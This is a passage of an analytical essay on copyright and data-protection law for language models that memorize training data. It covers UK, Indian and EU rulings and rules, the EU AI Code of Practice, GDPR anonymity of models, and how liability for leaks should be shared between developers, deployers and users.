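That left a claim for secondary infringement. In British law, this covers dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing them, so it differs from the American claims that the music publishers dropped. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to make it, whether or not any photographs remained in the finished model.

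Smith accepted part of this. She recognized that an "article" can be intangible, so a model could be one, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports that, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights, or parameters, had never contained or stored Getty's photographs.

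Her reading seems more natural. If a baker photocopied a cookbook without permission, most people wouldn't call the cakes infringing copies of the book. Getty could answer that training is how a model is made, whereas photocopying isn't how a cake is made. Even then, the finished product needn't contain the original.

The London ruling contradicts the Munich one less than it seems to. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not argue that the model was, or included, a copy of its photographs. The judge therefore did not have to decide what someone could extract from Stable Diffusion, whereas in Munich GEMA had examples of ChatGPT reproducing lyrics from its songs.

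The size of the model also suggests that it couldn't have stored most of its training images. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, said in 2022 that the company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, about enough for one or two letters of text. But Stable Diffusion did memorize at least one image, the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz described earlier. A claimant that could show the model had memorized its own pictures would have a stronger case than Getty's.

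Getty did win a few narrow trademark claims. Some images from older versions of Stable Diffusion included Getty or iStock watermarks, and the court held Stability rather than its users responsible for them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. A watermark can appear on a picture that copies no photograph, so blocking such images requires a filter that detects watermarks.

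In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks (Popple and Acton, 2026). She said the copyright point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software generally (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells lists Getty's appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy even if it had memorized nothing, regardless of any output filter.

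### Delhi: articles newer than the model

ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, asked the Delhi High Court to restrain OpenAI while ANI's copyright lawsuit against it continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes his decision as the first in India on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright.

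OpenAI admitted that it had temporarily stored ANI's articles during training. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, Bansal held that this storage involved ANI's right to control reproduction but was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. SCC Online's *Delhi HC’s Threefold Test for AI Training* explains that he relied on an exception for "private or personal use, including research". His finding concerns copies used for training, and a finished model that had memorized an article would raise a different question.

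ANI's evidence was poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI's models contained copies of its articles. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the articles ANI submitted were published after OpenAI trained the models. The models therefore could not have memorized them. The court concluded that ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles from an outside source, according to Michael Geist (2026). This didn't help ANI, because it hadn't included retrieval in its legal claim.

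Geist also explains that the court compared ChatGPT's answers with ANI's articles as complete works, not fragment by fragment, and found no substantial reproduction. Like the 80% matching test in the Times case, this approach could miss a filter's failure to block a few paragraphs copied word for word from a long report.

Developers can therefore learn very little from the ruling about memorized text. Intepat notes that the findings are provisional and have no bearing on the final outcome. At trial, ANI could test articles old enough to have been in the training data and try to add a claim about retrieval. Three days after the ruling, the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) made a minor correction to its text, replacing a reference to one American case about training, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, with another, *Kadrey v. Meta*.

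### The case for a copy inside the model

American courts haven't yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorized. Before any of these rulings, Cooper and Grimmelmann argued that it can. They relied on American law's definition of a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, with a machine's help if necessary. How the object stores the work doesn't matter. If you copy a Blu-ray of *Barbie* onto a hard drive, the drive becomes a copy of the film, even if you lower the resolution and change the file format.

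By the same reasoning, a model from which someone can recover the ferry novel is a copy of the novel, although nobody can point to the parameters that hold it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such a model to papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. Nobody could unroll the scrolls without destroying them, but scanning and machine learning have recently made it possible to read some of the text, which was there all along. In the same way, a prompt that first recovers a text in 2026 can reveal a copy that training created in 2023.

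However, a matching output doesn't always prove memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, then a parody about a diner that they had just written. It repeated both equally well. Both texts were in the prompts, so neither output was evidence of what the model had memorized.

AI companies have compared their models to video recorders. In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled that Sony wasn't liable for customers who used its recorders to infringe, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses. Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a new recorder contains no films and can record any film equally well, whereas a model can reproduce only the works it has memorized. They add that the Sony ruling protects a company only from liability for its customers' copies, so it wouldn't cover a copy that the developer made by training the model.

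They also reject the complaint that only "adversarial" users extract text. A credit-card company that loses customers' data to a hacker can't escape responsibility by saying that the hacker misused its system. The comparison is good, but it mainly supports a duty to build guardrails, since security rules don't usually expect a company to hold no data.

Some scholars reject the idea that memorization matters to copyright. Oren Bracha argues that training extracts unprotected information about how works are written, and that any copying during training is outside copyright law. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model that reproduces exact words must have kept more than general information. Their answer addresses the factual part of Bracha's argument, but not whether copyright should cover words that nobody reads.

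In their paper on separating memorization from copyright, Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the picture appears only after a separate program has interpreted the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply in *Probabilistic "Copies"* that extraction involves no such program, because the model under test generates the text itself.

Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether the copy should be illegal. A court could agree that the novel is in the model and still decide that keeping it there is fair use.

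### How easy does extraction have to be?

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model only where extracting it is "straightforward". Under this test, the same model could contain a copy of one book but not of another. Cooper also co-wrote the earlier essay, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits but had stopped by July 2026.

The first *Harry Potter* novel is at one extreme. Given a short passage from the opening, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all 304 pages, with a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting and American spelling. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call this a copy. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, is at the other extreme. The same procedure produced new text that mentioned some of the characters, and thousands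 of attempts yielded no significant part of the book.

Some works fall between these cases, appearing only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper say the model has memorized the text of these works in the technical sense but probably doesn't contain a legal copy. They compare what the model holds to ingredients that haven't yet been made into a meal.

The test is hard to apply because whether a model contains a "copy" could depend on a program that isn't part of the model. Suppose a model gives a memorized passage from the ferry novel a probability of one in 1,000, and every other possible continuation less than one in 100 million. Software that samples tokens according to these probabilities will produce the passage about once in 1,000 attempts. Software that searches for the most probable passage may produce it every time, even though the model is the same. Lemley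 and Cooper acknowledge this difficulty.

The answer could also change as researchers find better methods of extraction, even if the developer never changes the model. Developers also can't easily check in advance. Testing about 0.1% of one collection of roughly 200,000 books on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time, and that collection is only a small part of the training data.

Still, the test fits the European rulings rather well. GEMA won after obtaining lyrics with simple prompts, while Getty lost a case in which it didn't claim that anyone could extract its photographs from the model. The courts didn't apply the test, but judges elsewhere could use it to explain why both results might be right.

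### Should guardrails count?

A strong filter could stop the model from counting as a copy if "straightforward to extract" means from the product that users see, but the filter is irrelevant at this step if the phrase means from the model alone.

The second reading makes more sense for filters outside the model, because restricting access to a copy doesn't stop it from being a copy. Suppose two companies run the same model, which has memorized the ferry novel, and only one of them uses a filter. If the filter counted, only the company without it would have a copy of the novel, even though the models' parameters were identical. The other company could then create a copy by switching its filter off.

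Guardrails trained into a model make it harder to decide whether the model contains copies, because they change its parameters and may make text harder to extract. But the memorized text can remain in the model. Lemley and Cooper cite research in which further training made books recoverable again.

Lemley and Cooper would give guardrails a role at a later stage. American courts can excuse trivial copying, and when deciding whether to do so, they consider how easily people can observe the copied work. A painting that appears briefly in the background of a film may be excusable even if the camera shows all of it. Similarly, a court might excuse a copy that users can't practically get out of a chatbot. Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend existing law, and cite a study that found that arguments about trivial copying usually fail.

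It is probably better to consider guardrails under fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a company defending memorization as internal copying must actually keep it internal. The less a filter leaks, the stronger that defence would be. The court would then need tests of the model and evidence about the whole product, such as the leak rates from real conversations in the Times case. Like Sag's test, this would reward a developer for improving its filter, and the court wouldn't have to treat the copy as gone.

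Lemley and Cooper would prefer to change the law so that only copies that reach people count. A perfect filter would then be a complete defense to the novelist's claim about leaks, whatever the model contained. But no filter is perfect, and they doubt that Congress would improve the law if it tried.

Developers of open-weight models would be in the weakest position under a fair use test that considered guardrails, because they can't make anyone else use a filter. Lemley and Cooper see no good reason to expose these developers to more liability just because they distribute their models. Publishing a model doesn't make it memorize more, but the developer could no longer argue that the novel would stay inside the model.

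## European rules on copyright safeguards and personal data

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out what the policy should include. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, but European regulators disagree about whether a language model contains any.

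### What developers promise about output

Independent experts drafted the Code, and developers choose whether to sign it. The copyright chapter, available in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has five measures. Under Measure 1.4, which covers output, developers who sign promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service.

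The chapter doesn't specify any particular safeguard, so removing duplicates, training a model to refuse and running a Bloom filter could all count. It also doesn't set an acceptable leak rate or a minimum length for text to count as a copy. The measures expected depend partly on the developer's size, so a start-up can do less than Google. A developer whose filter missed the sentence about Marta wouldn't automatically have broken its promise.

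Both promises apply whether the developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. If the travel company rents a model, the developer still has to provide safeguards and can't leave them all to the travel company.

Open-source licences generally let people use a model for any purpose, so developers who release models under them can't easily prohibit particular uses. They only have to warn users in the model's documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, but they still have to provide technical safeguards. Since they can't make anyone else run a filter, they mostly have to reduce memorization in the model itself.

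Signatories also agree not to collect training data from websites that European courts or authorities recognize as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. This could also reduce leakage by keeping the dozen pirated copies of the ferry novel out of the training data.

The output measure covers only training content, not articles that a chatbot fetches from the web. The EU's Court of Justice is considering such fetching in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November that fetching an article to answer a question is an online use of a press publication. The technical copies involved may need permission, depending on the circumstances. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's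 articles. The judges don't have to follow his advice.

### How rightsholders can complain

Signatories must give rightsholders a point of contact and a way to submit complaints electronically. They must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

Anthropic has signed the Code, so if Claude recited the ferry novel, the novelist could complain even though Anthropic's guardrail agreement with the music publishers doesn't cover her. She would have to complain about a broken commitment, such as a lack of reasonable safeguards. The Code doesn't entitle her to have the book added to a filter. Its phrase "a reasonable time" is also no more precise than the wording of the music publishers' agreement.

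### How the measure changed between drafts

The experts rewrote the output measure in every draft:

| Version | What developers would promise |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Take reasonable measures against infringing output in products built on the model. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Make best efforts to prevent overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its training data), to reduce the risk of output that closely resembles protected training works. |
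| Third draft, March 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to limit memorization that leads to repeated infringement, and prohibit infringing uses, except for open-source models. |
| Final version, July 2025 | Provide technical safeguards against infringing output, and prohibit infringing uses or, for open-source models, warn users about them. |

The first draft would have involved deployers much more, by encouraging developers to supply a model only to companies that promised to prevent repeated copies. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, objected in *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) that this would interfere with lawful uses such as private copying, quotation, parody and teaching. Some AI companies also objected, pointing out that the relevant part of the AI Act applies only to model providers.

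The second draft of the code dropped the obligation on deployers, but a critic writing for Tech Policy Press still compared its overfitting measure to the "upload filters" in an earlier dispute over EU copyright law. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) referred to memorization instead of overfitting. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair later considered removing the measure because "memorisation" has no legal definition. The final version doesn't use the term.

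For developers, the final Code is stricter than the third draft. It covers infringing output even if the model doesn't produce it repeatedly, and it doesn't let developers dismiss complaints as "excessive". Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, from a Swedish rightsholders' group, had argued that the third draft weakened the copyright measures and restricted complaints. The final Code is more lenient on deployers, since it no longer calls for developers to make them promise anything beyond obeying the terms of service.

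Rightsholders also lost some transparency. The Code only encourages developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy, so a novelist may not be able to find out which safeguards a developer uses.

### Who signed, and what difference it makes

Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. Other developers must show compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

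The Code's copyright chapter states that following the Code doesn't amount to complying with copyright law, so OpenAI, which has signed the Code, couldn't use its signature as a defense against GEMA's copyright lawsuit.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews (2025). The first list included no Chinese companies. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies can withdraw at any time. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed.

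Meta refused to sign the Code at all, saying it restricted innovation. This gap is significant because Meta develops Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorized *Harry Potter*. The AI Act still requires Meta to have a copyright policy, but Meta has made no specific promise about infringing output.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, adds that the Commission's AI Office can order a developer to take a model off the market.

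The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), but it may not turn to copyright until later. Its new enforcement team began with 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), and Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the office to deal with safety and security first. The office doesn't appear to have fined anyone over a copyright policy.

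Gao explains that anybody can now submit a complaint about a developer, and that companies that build on a model have their own channel for reporting problems such as an inadequate copyright policy. The travel company could use that channel if the developer ignored repeated leaks, and the novelist could complain as a member of the public. But a fine on the developer wouldn't compensate her, so she might still have to sue.

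### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person, and it doesn't cover anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, a company can store and run it without applying the GDPR to the model itself, but the GDPR still covers any personal data in the prompts.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. In December 2024, it published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in response to questions from Ireland's authority. The EDPB concluded that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case. A model designed to provide such data, for example by imitating a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

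For other models, the EDPB considers the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model and the likelihood that a query could produce it, intentionally or not. Both must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used. Suppose a developer checks whether a model reveals the phone numbers of 100,000 people, and it reveals three. The average risk is 0.003%, but the model would still fail if ordinary queries could easily produce those three numbers.

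Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time required and the available technology. Who has access also matters, because a model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one anybody can download.

Output filters help with only part of this test, because they make queries less likely to produce personal data but may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. Reducing the personal data used in training, or training with differential privacy, can lower both risks. The EDPB also warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the kinds of attack the test covers. Google's clean result for personal information in Gemini 2.5 would therefore be useful evidence but not enough by itself.

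A model that fails the anonymity test can still be legal, but whoever uses it needs a legal basis for processing the personal data in it. A common basis is "legitimate interest", which requires a company to show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that people's rights don't outweigh that purpose. An output filter can help with the second requirement, because the EDPB lists filters among the measures that can reduce the effect on people's privacy.

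### If the developer used personal data unlawfully

If a developer has trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, an authority can fine the developer or restrict its processing. The authority can also order the developer to delete some or all of the training data or, if proportionate, the model itself. Retraining the model might be enough to avoid having to delete it.

If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the deployer to have made an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer obtained those data lawfully. The deployer should check the source of the data, including whether it was a data breach, and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The greater the risk to the people whose data the developer used, the more thorough the assessment should be.

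This could be a lot to ask of the travel company, which has no access to the training data. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that examining how a model was trained would take considerable effort. Checking for published rulings is much easier, so a deployer would have little excuse for not doing at least that.

If the model is anonymous, the developer's earlier violation shouldn't affect whether others can use it, but the developer's claim isn't enough to establish anonymity.

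### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had argued instead that language models contain no personal data, so simply storing one doesn't involve the GDPR. On this view, people can ask a deployer to correct or delete information in a chatbot's input and output, but not in the model itself. Developers must train lawfully, but a violation doesn't affect anyone else's use of the finished model.

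The authority bases its main argument on how models split text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller", for example, might become "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's parameters make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts, but the authority says this reflects a pattern in German rather than a fact about Mia. It contrasts these fragments with a vehicle identification number, which exists to identify a particular car and can lead to its owner.

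This is fairly convincing for a common surname, but much less so for a longer passage. A model also splits the ferry novel into tokens, yet it can still reproduce whole sentences. If it reliably completes "Mia Müller lives at" with her actual address, it has retained a fact about her, however it stores that fact. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even in a coded form that only a machine can read. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can be personal data because they memorize it.

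The authority also argues that extraction takes effort, because it usually requires a deliberate attack, which may be illegal in Germany and demands expertise. It acknowledges a study in which the queries cost only $200, but says this leaves out staff time and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of data. A researcher needs that comparison to prove memorization, but someone who wants Mia's phone number can check it by calling.

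Effort is also part of the EDPB's test, so the EDPB and Hamburg could agree that a particular model is anonymous if extraction is hard enough. They disagree about whether a model can ever contain personal data. The EDPB's view carries more weight because its opinion was addressed to every national authority, while Hamburg presented its paper as a contribution to debate. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, was still asking for comments on the subject in August 2025, according to its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

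### A hospital that rents a model

Suppose a hospital in Hamburg rents a language model to draft discharge letters. A doctor asks for a letter about a patient named Jonas Keller, and the draft includes the home address and depression diagnosis of a different Jonas Keller, whose details the developer had scraped from a stolen clinic database.

On the EDPB's view, the developer and the hospital have different duties:

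| Issue | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Have a legal basis for using personal data, plus a specific exception for health data | Check the data's source and any published rulings before using the model |
| Claim that the model is anonymous | Test the model and document the results | Ask for evidence |
| Leaked details in a letter | Reduce the risk in the model and its service | Prevent disclosure where possible, and correct or delete the details |
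| Further training on the hospital's records | Depends on its role in that training | Have a legal basis and protect patients' rights |
| Copyright safeguards, if the developer has signed the Code | Provide them | None under the Code, though copyright law still applies |

Before launch, the hospital and the developer also have to settle their legal roles. The developer might process the data only on the hospital's instructions, or both might decide how to use the data and share responsibility. If they don't settle this, each could refer Keller to the other.

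The hospital is in a better position than the developer to catch this leak. It already has the patient's record, so it doesn't need an index of everyone's address and diagnosis, which would itself be a privacy problem. Its software could compare every address and diagnosis in the draft with that record and flag any that didn't match. This would also catch details the model had invented.

Hamburg's authority would agree that the hospital must deal with the incorrect letter. It also tells organizations that rent a model to choose a provider that protects against extraction, and those that run one themselves to add filters. But in its view, the stolen database wouldn't affect the hospital's right to keep using the model, and Keller couldn't ask the developer to remove his details from it, so another hospital could receive the same address and diagnosis.

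If the hospital were to train the model further on its own records, Hamburg's authority would recommend using as little personal data as possible, and preferably synthetic data. Restricting the assistant to hospital staff would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it, because the assistant could still show a receptionist diagnoses they shouldn't see.

The AI Act may give the hospital more documents to check. Developers of high-risk systems will have to declare that they comply with EU data protection law, although the EDPB says authorities don't have to treat this declaration as conclusive. The European Commission's *AI Act* classes AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery as high-risk, but an assistant that only drafts letters may not be. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.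 The GDPR already applies, so the hospital can't wait for those rules before checking its model.

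## Should developers alone be responsible?

European law gives developers and deployers separate duties, but people who build AI systems disagree about who should have the main responsibility. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in 2024 and asked who is ultimately responsible for safeguarding privacy in AI. Nine named governments and regulators, eight named the companies that provide AI, four named users, and four named universities. The developers also disagreed about how urgent leaks are, with seven ranking memorization and leakage as the most urgent of five privacy risks and six ranking it as the least urgent.

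The sample is small, and 11 of the 25 were on the deployers' side, working on adding AI to other products. Still, it shows that the industry has no settled view. American courts had also made no final decisions on copyright liability in generative AI cases as of July 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026).

### The case for developers alone

The music publishers suing Anthropic argue that the developer should be responsible for copied lyrics, and GEMA won on that basis against OpenAI in Munich. Neither case depended on the role of a separate deployer, so neither plaintiff has had to argue that developers alone should be responsible, but their reasons tend to support that view.

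The developer chooses the training data, so it can leave the ferry novel out. It knows, or can look up, which texts the model trained on. It can also fix a problem once for everyone, whereas each deployer would need its own filter. One developer whom Klymenko and colleagues interviewed thought the answer for personal data was simply not to train on anything that shouldn't come out.

American law also holds people liable for copying by accident. George Harrison was found liable for copying "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", even though the court accepted that he had done so subconsciously. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, think this rule fits generative AI surprisingly well when the same party supplies both the model and the prompt. For example, a developer that generates sample pictures for its website could check them for resemblance to existing works,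 just as Harrison could have asked more people whether his tune sounded familiar.

The main objection is that developers know less than this argument assumes. Lee and colleagues note that some datasets still contained examples repeated more than 60,000 times, even though their makers claimed to have removed duplicates. Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, add that nobody can trace the origin of every item, because people upload works they don't own to databases that are supposed to be free to use. Finished models are even harder to inspect. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that a developer can't query a model for a list of everything it has memorized or of the prompts that would produce it. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* argues that holding AI platforms liable regardless of what they know would discourage investment in useful AI.

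However, the developer knows more about the training data than anyone else. The travel company has never seen it, and the company's customers may not know that the ferry novel exists. Lee and colleagues also suggest that a court might have little sympathy for a developer who can't remove a work from a model, since the developer chose to mix infringing and non-infringing material.

This is a good reason to give developers the largest share of responsibility. They shouldn't bear all of it, though, because a deployer can also introduce leaks, as the travel company might by fine-tuning the model on customers' emails.

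### The case for blaming users who set out to copy

Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude for lyrics makes the copy. Cohen, whose work aims to protect blameless users, agrees in the extreme case, saying the copying is clearly the user's fault if they tell a model to print a particular text. National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) raises the same question for businesses, since their employees now use these tools for everyday work.

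Lee and colleagues distinguish requested copies from accidental ones, much as in the lyrics examples, but they also describe a case in which both the user and the developer choose to copy. A user requests a screenplay for *Frozen 3* from a service whose developer trained it on film scripts to write sequels. The user wants something close to the existing films, and the developer built the service to provide it, so both could be direct infringers.

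The best objection to blaming the user is that the copied words come mostly from the model. If blaming the user excused the developer, the developer would also have less reason to make extraction difficult.

Developers and the users who extract training data can both be responsible for a leak. Similarly, a burglar is still guilty if the landlord fitted a bad lock, and the tenant can still complain about the lock.

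This argument works only for deliberate copying. Cohen notes that users have no feasible, general way to tell confidently whether an output infringes copyright, and mistakes can be expensive. American courts can normally award $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, or as little as $200 for some innocent infringers. Lee and colleagues describe an award in this range as a serious threat to an individual but barely noticeable to OpenAI or Google. Users who lose may also have to pay the other side's legal fees, so they might settle even with a good defence.

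### The case for making responsibility follow control

Lee and colleagues describe generative AI as a supply chain that runs from creative works through datasets, training and fine-tuning to a product and its output. Different companies can control different stages. Whether a model draws Snoopy or an ordinary beagle depends on its training pictures, later fine-tuning, the software around it and the user's prompt. They decline to say who should be liable, but they conclude that copyright problems can't be confined to one link in the chain. The European Data Protection Board takes a similar view of privacy, because it expects deployers to check the models they use.

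Under this approach, the travel company would be responsible for personal data it added through fine-tuning, leaks it caused by switching off a filter, and text copied from documents it had connected to the assistant. It wouldn't be the first party held responsible for a passage that its rented model had already memorized.

The developer would keep some responsibility after selling access, because it can cut off a customer. Lee and colleagues compare a developer that keeps supplying a customer who blatantly infringes copyright to a distributor who sold blank cassettes made to the exact length of Michael Jackson's cassettes.

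The problem is that each company can blame the others. The novelist has only a screenshot, so she can't tell whether her text came from the original training, the fine-tuning or an uploaded file. She could spend all her money suing the wrong company.

But the companies can usually find out. They can run the same prompt many times on the original model to see whether it produces the passage without the fine-tuning. They can also compare the answer with any documents the assistant retrieved, and run the answer through the filter that the deployer switched off. Lee and colleagues note that companies could use detailed logs to check whether a user or an outside source supplied the text. Such logs would contain private conversations, so companies would have to protect and eventually delete them.

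The novelist shouldn't have to find out who caused the leak. A sensible rule would let her claim against whichever company gave her text to the public. That company could then recover the money from whoever caused the leak, as some of the indemnity contracts already allow.

### The case for protecting developers who take precautions

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act gives websites that host users' uploads a "safe harbour" from copyright liability. If a user posts a pirated film, the site can avoid liability by removing it promptly when the owner sends a valid notice, provided the site meets some other conditions. Lee and colleagues explain that the safe harbour mostly doesn't fit generative AI, because the developer, not a user, chose the training data.

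Henderson and colleagues suggest a similar safe harbour for companies whose models have strong technical safeguards. They also think courts could consider reasonable efforts to prevent copying when deciding fair use and indirect liability, as a court did in Tiffany's trademark case against eBay. In a 2025 note for a New York University law journal, Anderson proposes a test for indirect liability based on "reasonable alternative design". In tort law, a product's design can be defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a chatbot that leaks lyrics, the alternative might be the same chatbot with a better filter.

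Sag (2026) argues in *Copyright’s Jagged Frontier* that American law already rewards precautions. Courts in two cases about AI training treated safeguards against infringing output as relevant to fair use, and Sag thinks a developer's direct liability also depends on foreseeability and reasonable precautions. The fair use analysis in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) separates the amount of a work used from the amount made available to the public, and an output filter can reduce only the amount made available. But the report's influence is uncertain because the Office released it as a pre-publication version less than a day before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*.

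Clear rules would especially help new companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Generative AI, Copyright Infringement, and Fair Use* (2025) describes legal uncertainty as a kind of tax that raises the cost of capital and protects established companies. A start-up can follow a list of required safeguards more easily than it can pay for years of litigation.

But removing something from a model is harder than removing a file from a website, because a notice to a website identifies an existing file, while a notice to an AI company concerns future outputs, which may all differ slightly. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that must stop drawing Elsa. The developer might have to steer it away from blonde cartoon characters in blue dresses, and then it couldn't draw Alice in Wonderland or Cinderella at the ball either.

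A safe harbour could also protect companies with bad filters. Microsoft's contract requires customers to run a filter but doesn't require the filter to work, and a similar law would leave the novelist worse off. Henderson and colleagues accept that protection should depend on how strong the safeguards are. A regulator could therefore require a fixed test and a deadline, both of which the music publishers' agreement with Anthropic lacked, and publish the results. It would need different tests for different media because, as Sag points out, copying a few notes can be enough to infringe a song, while infringing prose usually requires much closer copying.

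Strict filters have the opposite problem of blocking lawful uses. Sag discusses Katrina Geddes's argument that copyright filters on AI platforms suppress users' lawful expression, including many fair uses. He answers that filters can lead to licensing. YouTube has paid rightsholders more than $12 billion through Content ID, its system for matching uploads to a catalogue of protected works. Rightsholders choose to earn money from over 90% of claims instead of blocking the video. Sag sees Disney's deal with OpenAI, and the settlements major record labels reached with the music generators Suno and Udio, as signs that AI is heading the same way. This only partly answers Geddes, because a reviewer who lawfully quotes two sentences of the ferry novel shouldn't have to pay for them.

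American companies may also need a safe harbour less than they did. Agentic Phenomenology's *Art & Culture Law* (2026), an online digest, reports that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox v. Sony* ended the "knowledge plus" standard for secondary liability. If a company no longer becomes liable by knowing about a user's infringement and failing to act, it risks less by ignoring the novelist's notice. It would then want a safe harbour mainly to protect it from direct liability.

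### Who can prevent a leak most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it most cheaply. The aim is to minimize the total cost of accidents and of preventing them.

Sag draws on a related idea from the economist Ronald Coase, that people can negotiate around legal rules. If negotiating were free, it would matter less who was responsible at the start, because the parties could pay whoever was best placed to prevent the leak. The novelist can't negotiate with millions of chatbot users, so it matters a lot who is responsible at the start.

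Suppose 1,000 companies deploy the same chatbot model, 10 million people use their products, and the model accidentally leaks passages from the novel 100 times a year. Each leak does $50 of harm. The developer could stop 90 of the leaks by spending $500 to add the novel to its filter. The deployers could also stop 90, but each would have to spend $200 on its own filter. If every user spent a minute, worth 25 cents, checking for copies, they might stop ten. These figures are invented, but the differences in scale are realistic.

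| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Harm from remaining leaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Developer | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Deployers | $200,000 | $500 | $200,500 |
| Users | $2,500,000 | $4,500 | $2,504,500 |

The developer is clearly the least-cost avoider here. Making the deployers or users responsible would be worse than doing nothing.

The answer changes if the leaks are more harmful. Suppose each one reveals somebody's diagnosis and does $50,000 of harm, and the other figures stay the same. The developer's filter still lets through ten leaks, so the total cost is $500,500. If the deployers also run filters and catch nine of those ten, the total falls to $250,500. Shared responsibility can therefore make sense for medical records even if it is wasteful for short quotations from a novel.

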